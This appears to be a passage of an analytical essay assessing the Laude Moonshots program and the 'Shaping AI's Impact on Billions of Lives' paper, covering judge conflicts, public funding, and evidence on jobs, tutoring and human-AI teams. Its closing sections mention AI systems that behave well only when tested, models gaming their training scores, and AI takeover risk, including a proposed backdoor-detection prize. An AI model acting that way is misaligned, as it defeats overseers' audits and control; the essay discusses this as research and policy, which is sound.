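Six months was also too short to test some of the ideas. A reskilling team could not have qualified for the Rapid Upskilling prize in that time, because the judges need to see a year of earnings after the course. The committee had to choose reskilling labs largely by how promising they seemed.

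Laude also put more emphasis on labs than the paper did. The paper's eighteen prizes would have cost at least $18 million in total. Laude is instead committing about $40 million to four labs, and designing a prize is one of the tasks it gave its seed teams.

### One of the four labs

By April 2026 Laude had promised to pay for at least one lab and was looking for other donors to fund more. In a news report on the finalists, Nietzel expected the committee to pick one project. The committee picked four after the teams presented their plans in San Francisco in October.

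One of them, the Center for Edge Medicine, grew out of JupyterHealth. In its announcement, the center (2026) uses "edge" to mean daily life outside the clinic, where it says most of what affects people's health happens. Doctors now see a patient with diabetes or heart disease a few times a year and know little about what happens between visits. The center wants to combine medical records with continuous data from wearable sensors so that an AI system could detect changes early and help choose a treatment.

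The center will begin at UCSF with patients who have related heart, kidney and metabolic diseases, and later adapt the approach to other conditions and hospitals. It plans to use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, to learn from every patient which care works best. All of its work will be open for others to use and extend.

This is closer to the healthcare moonshot than the Virtual Embryo is. It also addresses a practical obstacle that Cuéllar and colleagues describe in the 2026 article: few health systems have the infrastructure to install, update and monitor AI tools. The center promises "measurable improvements in patient care" at UCSF but doesn't specify in its announcement which measure should improve, by how much, or compared with what. The paper calls for randomized trials in hospitals where possible, and a system that learns by trial and error on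 patients seems a particularly good candidate.

The center also runs an Innovation Challenge, which invites teams to propose ways of using JupyterHealth to improve care. As the center describes it, the challenge is a call for ideas rather than an inducement prize, which would go to whoever first met a stated target.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

Two weeks after the center announced its award, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman attacked the whole program in a blog post, *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He agrees that the usual way of funding science wastes time. If 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays for one year of work, together they spend more time on applications than the fellowship supports. But he doubts that Moonshots is the remedy, and compares its seed grants, six-month deadline and demo day to those of a startup accelerator, a program that gives young companies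 a little money and then presents them to investors.

The comparison is apt, but Bak-Coleman overlooks that unsuccessful applicants lost less time than they would have if all 125 teams had written full proposals for a $10 million lab. The first proposal was only four pages long, and Laude paid the finalists to prepare the long one. The greater danger is that a demo day favors projects that are easy to show on a stage, which gives an app an advantage over a careful study of wages.

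Bak-Coleman also thinks the topics suit the technology industry. He uses the term "industrial selection" for the way companies can influence science without corrupting anyone, by funding honest researchers whose questions happen to be convenient. For example, a sugar company might fund research on exercise and obesity. His example from Moonshots is workforce reskilling, which he thinks rests on an unstated assumption that AI will take everyone's job. He overstates the case, since retraining people would be pointless if no jobs were left.

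The milestones Laude left out are better evidence for his argument. They include detailed audits of AI systems and detecting the use of copyrighted work and paying its owners, both of which could cost AI companies money. But Laude also left out education, where companies already sell AI tutors, so its choices don't consistently follow the industry's interests.

### Judges on the winning teams

Bak-Coleman's most serious objection concerns the selection committee. Its 27 members included five of the paper's nine authors: Cuéllar, Dean, Hennessy, Konwinski and Patterson, who chaired it. Another five members were on teams that won seed grants. They came from four of the eight winning teams, including both in civic discourse. Erik Brynjolfsson, whom the authors had interviewed for the paper, and Diyi Yang are on the Stanford team studying work. James Zou is on the Virtual Embryo team, Michiel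 Bakker on the Harvard and MIT team, and David Rand on the Cornell team.

Three more judges were on teams that won smaller grants, and Zou was on one of those teams too. By Bak-Coleman's count, eight of the 13 academics on the committee who were likely to have applied received money. If all 13 had applied with the average team's one-in-five chance, two or three would have won. The comparison is rough, because people eminent enough to judge a competition probably write better proposals than most applicants. These results don't establish whether the judges won on merit or through favoritism, but they show why a funder needs strict rules when its judges can apply.

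Laude announced the committee on October 8, 2025, seven weeks before the final deadline, so it had time to set such rules. When it presented the winners, it praised the judges at length but didn't explain whether they withdrew from decisions about their own teams. Withdrawing would remove only the most obvious conflict, because a judge could still help a team by giving its rivals low marks, and the other judges would have to assess a colleague's proposal. Barring judges from applying would be safest, though the committee would lose some of its best experts or the competition some of its best applicants.

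Laude defends the committee by saying it had experts in every subject and the confidence to turn down famous people. Patterson writes that it rejected proposals from Nobel and Turing laureates when a less famous team had a more promising idea, and calls it the best committee he has served on in fifty years of research. But the winning UCLA team includes Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026).

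In the 2026 article, Cuéllar and colleagues argue that an independent committee of research leaders would ease fears of industry influence. They compare it to the committees that choose winners of the Turing Award and other industry-sponsored honors. But this committee was not independent in the usual sense, because Konwinski was both a judge and the main donor, and other judges came from Google, Microsoft and the AI company Hugging Face. It also included an Anthropic executive if Cuéllar was still a member when it chose the labs in October 2026. No judge helps lead the lab at UCSF and Berkeley, although Patterson is an emeritus professor at Berkeley.

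### Public money in a philanthropic program

Bak-Coleman, linking to an award page, says the National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $17.25 million to Moonshots. He puts the cost of both rounds at about $44 million, which matches four labs at $10 million each plus the $4.1 million in earlier grants. On these figures, taxpayers are paying about 39% of the total. Bak-Coleman, an outspoken opponent of the Trump administration's science policy, connects the award to the administration's call for new ways of funding research.

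He also writes that the program "nearly outspends" the NSF, which he says spent just $95 million this year. He links to an article about the agency's social science research, so the figure presumably covers only that field. Even so, the whole program costs less than half that amount, and the NSF's contribution to it equals 18% of the $95 million.

The public contribution still clearly departs from the authors' plan to rely on philanthropy for research money. In April 2026 the Laude Institute still described its funding as Konwinski's pledge and gifts from individual technologists. Patterson argued then that federal funding was under pressure, that AI companies were luring the best academics into secret, proprietary work, and that philanthropy could keep some of them at universities, doing research that anyone could use. But he also wrote that Laude was not against federal funding and wanted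 to combine the strengths of universities, industry and the public sector. An NSF grant is compatible with that aim, and may have helped Laude pay for four labs instead of one. The grant also makes the conflicts of interest a public concern, because a private donor helped choose the committee that would decide how to spend taxpayers' money, and sat on it himself.

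## How the paper's assumptions stand at the end of 2026

When Cuéllar and colleagues published their paper, ChatGPT was two years old, and researchers had had little time to measure how such systems affected jobs and schools. Researchers now have far more evidence, and the systems are much better.

### When productivity creates jobs

The advice to raise productivity in fields with elastic demand is based on history. The United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, even though better tools and faster hardware let each of them do much more. Farmers became more productive too, but Americans did not eat much more when food got cheaper, and the number of farm jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020.

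A simple model explains the difference. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor of A and the price falls to 1/A of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity e, customers buy A^e times as much. Each worker produces A times as much, so the number of jobs changes by a factor of A^(e−1). Doubling productivity multiplies jobs by 1.41 if e is 1.5, but by 0.71 if e is 0.5.

Prices often fall more slowly than productivity rises, because wages are only part of the cost. If wages are half the cost, doubling productivity lowers the cost by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would then buy 54% more, and the industry would need 23% fewer workers even though demand is elastic.

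"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" cites the economist James Bessen on elastic and inelastic demand. Bessen also argues that elasticity tends to fall as a market fills. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and they bought much more whenever the price dropped. Mills hired more weavers even as machines took over most of the work. Once people had full wardrobes, cheaper cloth brought few extra sales, and further automation cut jobs. Software could go the same way, so fifty years of growth in programming doesn't show that the next doubling of productivity will create jobs. Some of that growth also came from a 60% rise in the American population and from uses for computers that nobody had thought of in 1970.

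The model fails altogether once a technology needs no worker. One of the paper's examples is telephone operators, whose number fell about 300-fold between 1970 and 2020. People made far more calls as calls got cheaper, but automatic switches connected them, so extra demand could not bring the operators back.

Cuéllar and colleagues count demand for education and healthcare as elastic, and point to staff shortages in both. But a shortage means that employers can't find enough workers at current pay, not that people would use much more care if the price fell. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s, found that a 1% rise in the price patients paid reduced their use of care by only about 0.2%. By that measure, demand for healthcare in the United States is inelastic. Cuéllar and colleagues may still be right about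 countries like Honduras, where many people can hardly get to a doctor.

### Young workers and call centers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his coauthors Chandar and Chen studied AI's effect on jobs using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

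Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Programmers were among the first affected. In the original version of the study, from August 2025, employment of the youngest software developers was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations.

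Economists dispute how much of this AI caused. Some, including Iscenko and Curto Millet, have found that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see such differences in their own data, especially around the pandemic. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates, and adjusting for education cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson's team replies that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also find that the declines occur where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

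That last pattern supports the authors' preference for tools that help people over tools that replace them. But the results also point to a limit of the rule about elastic demand, which covers the number of jobs but not who gets them. A field can add jobs overall while hiring fewer beginners, and the people the Rapid Upskilling milestone is meant to help would be beginners in their new occupations.

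Call centers are a harder case for the paper. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, only 10.8% of call center workers who change jobs move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software, while half move to other service, sales or office work, usually for less money.

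The Philippines is an apparent exception. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure also covers information technology and back-office work, so it is weak evidence about call center jobs alone. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI may be making it easier to trade labor across languages. If so, a Filipino worker with an AI tool could take calls that once went to someone in a richer country. Jobs could then grow in the Philippines while shrinking worldwide, which would fit the paper's view that AI affects countries differently but would not show that cheaper calls create more call center jobs in total.

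### Do people and AI do better together?

According to the first guideline, people and AI systems working together can do more than either alone. The paper cites studies in which AI made young lawyers 22% faster at standard tasks and programmers 56% faster. But these studies compared people who had AI with people who did not. Showing that a team does better than either of its members would also require testing the AI alone.

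Cuéllar and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote on medicine. Clinicians correctly identified 81% of skin cancers without help from an AI system and 86% with it. But in another study, language models did better on their own. The authors take this as a sign that the way doctors and AI systems interact needs more work.

This result was common. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI. To compare different tasks, they used standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. Teams of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result depended on which was better to begin with. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 below the AI when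 the AI was better.

Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) also reports these figures. The participants were poor at judging when to trust the AI. In the other, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. People who knew more about birds than the AI did could also tell when it was likely to be wrong.

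Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have now repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. Still, the guideline is wrong as a general rule. It may also become less accurate over time. "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" assumes that AI will keep improving at least as fast as before, and each improvement adds to the tasks that AI does better than people.

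Even the gain over people working alone isn't guaranteed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower on software they knew well. The trial was small and today's tools are far better, but it shows that a speedup measured on one kind of programming task may not carry over to another.

The authors' best reply is that they want a person involved not only for accuracy but also to step in when an AI system goes wrong. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy might be worth having if they prevent a few disasters. That depends on the doctor staying alert, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after seeing many correct outputs. A hospital could test its doctors' vigilance by inserting known errors into the AI's recommendations and counting how many they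 caught.

Dividing the work may help more than having a person review everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they did not test whether the division caused the difference. This suggests narrowing the guideline so that developers test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together before deciding who does what.

### AI in the classroom

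Good evidence on AI in education is scarce, despite the many papers on it. For a Stanford review in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Most of the newer studies involved college students rather than schoolchildren. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, called the evidence "emerging" but not clear-cut. Weaker research can make AI look much better. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit that found serious flaws in published reviews of the subject, all of which reached favorable conclusions.

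Students tend to learn more when AI explains material or guides their practice than when it does the work for them, although Walker and colleagues found that neither use helps consistently. In one Brazilian experiment, undergraduates with AI finished a presentation sooner but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students studied for one session with or without AI and then took a test without it. Scores rose substantially in both groups, but the gain was about a quarter larger with AI. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

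One of the largest recent trials strengthens the case for the paper's Worldwide Tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) assigned 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to spend an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Everyone took a practice test for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, before and after. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or 1.5 to 2 extra correct answers out of 27. On average, they raised scores by 0.6 points less than the human tutors did, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 4 points either way. They could not establish that the two were equivalent for the verbal section alone.

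In a trial by the company Handshake AI, the cheapest model, Gemma 4 31B, cost less than 7 cents a session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour. Its students made gains equivalent to those of students with human tutors. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a tutor on every phone. But the students were young adults who had chosen to take part, and they took the second test right after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show whether a ten-year-old would keep using such a tutor for a year or remember what it taught.

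Teachers may be able to help with that, as the authors argue. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, describes a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that an AI model drafted and sent 76.4% of them with almost no changes. The students did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The trial suggests that one tutor could eventually supervise several conversations at once, but it doesn't show how well the AI would teach unsupervised.

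The evidence on tools for teachers challenges the paper more strongly. In England, AI reduced the time teachers spent preparing lessons with no detectable loss of quality, the result envisaged in the Teacher's Aide milestone. But when researchers gave teachers in Türkiye a general AI assistant, their students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change overall but fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers had mostly used the assistant to produce materials, which they revised little.

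The Turkish assistant could have saved time and pleased teachers, which is all the Teacher's Aide milestone measures, while harming students. User surveys of the Worldwide Tutor could mislead in the same way. In a German experiment, student teachers enjoyed analyzing physics data with a chatbot more than with a spreadsheet, but learned no more. Both milestones need a test of what students can do without AI, which would apply the paper's own guideline on rigorous evaluation more strictly.

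### Leaving general AI aside

The paper's reason for concentrating on specific uses was plausible in 2024. Cuéllar and colleagues observed that one AI system could write a bedtime story and another could beat anyone at Go, but no single system could do both, and they called such systems "practically useless" outside their specialties. The tutors in the GRE trial, by contrast, were general-purpose models with two simple prompts, and similar models also write software and do research. A tutor, a journalist's aide and a scientist's aide may now need less separate research than the authors expected, because one underlying model can serve for all three.

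AI has moved furthest beyond the paper's assumptions in science. The authors wanted a scientist's aide mainly for paperwork and for keeping up with new publications. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents selected the relevant studies from 15,495 records, extracted the numbers and combined them, with little human help. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they cannot be sure how many errors remain.

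The scientist's aide was a sensible target for 2024, but by late 2026 it was too modest. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents could complete an estimated 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so human researchers still had plenty to do.

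"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" treats Amodei's far more ambitious forecast, a century of biological progress in a decade, as requiring expertise in only one domain. But Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines "powerful AI" much more broadly, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. The system could work alone for days or weeks, and millions of copies could run at once. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, but his definition is at least as broad as the AGI that the paper declines to discuss. The paper's science moonshot therefore depends on the kind of AI it leaves out.

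Progress in mathematics makes part of that forecast more believable. It is weaker evidence about biology, because new drugs, unlike proofs, must go through experiments and trials. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world may limit how fast such a system can work. The forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so nobody can yet say whether it was right.

Amodei's essay describes what might happen if everything goes well, and treats the risks as the main obstacle. The eighteen milestones cover the benefits but hardly cover those risks. None involves developing a method for keeping advanced AI under human control. Implementable AI Audits comes closest, but an AI system that behaved well only during tests could pass such an audit.

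"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" does give the issue some attention. It says that increasingly capable systems can behave in unexpected ways, especially when many AI agents interact, and it calls for research into how to tell from a model's inner workings whether it is lying. That goal could have been a nineteenth milestone. For example, one team might secretly train some models to misbehave when they appeared to be unobserved, and a prize could go to whoever identified those models most reliably.

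In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high" (covered by Forbes Australia in *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano was not criticizing the paper, and many AI researchers think a takeover is much less likely. But even a small chance of one would justify making its prevention one of the paper's eighteen research targets.

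Cuéllar and colleagues could fairly answer that they chose to focus on near-term effects. They praise serious research on AGI, and say that progress toward it may speed up both the benefits and the risks they describe. A paper that covers seven fields in 30 pages has to leave something out, and other researchers were already working on the control of advanced AI. That was a reasonable division of labor if the danger lay well beyond the period the paper covered. But the three to five years they allowed for many of the milestones run until the end of 2029, and Christiano's three years end before then, in November 2029.
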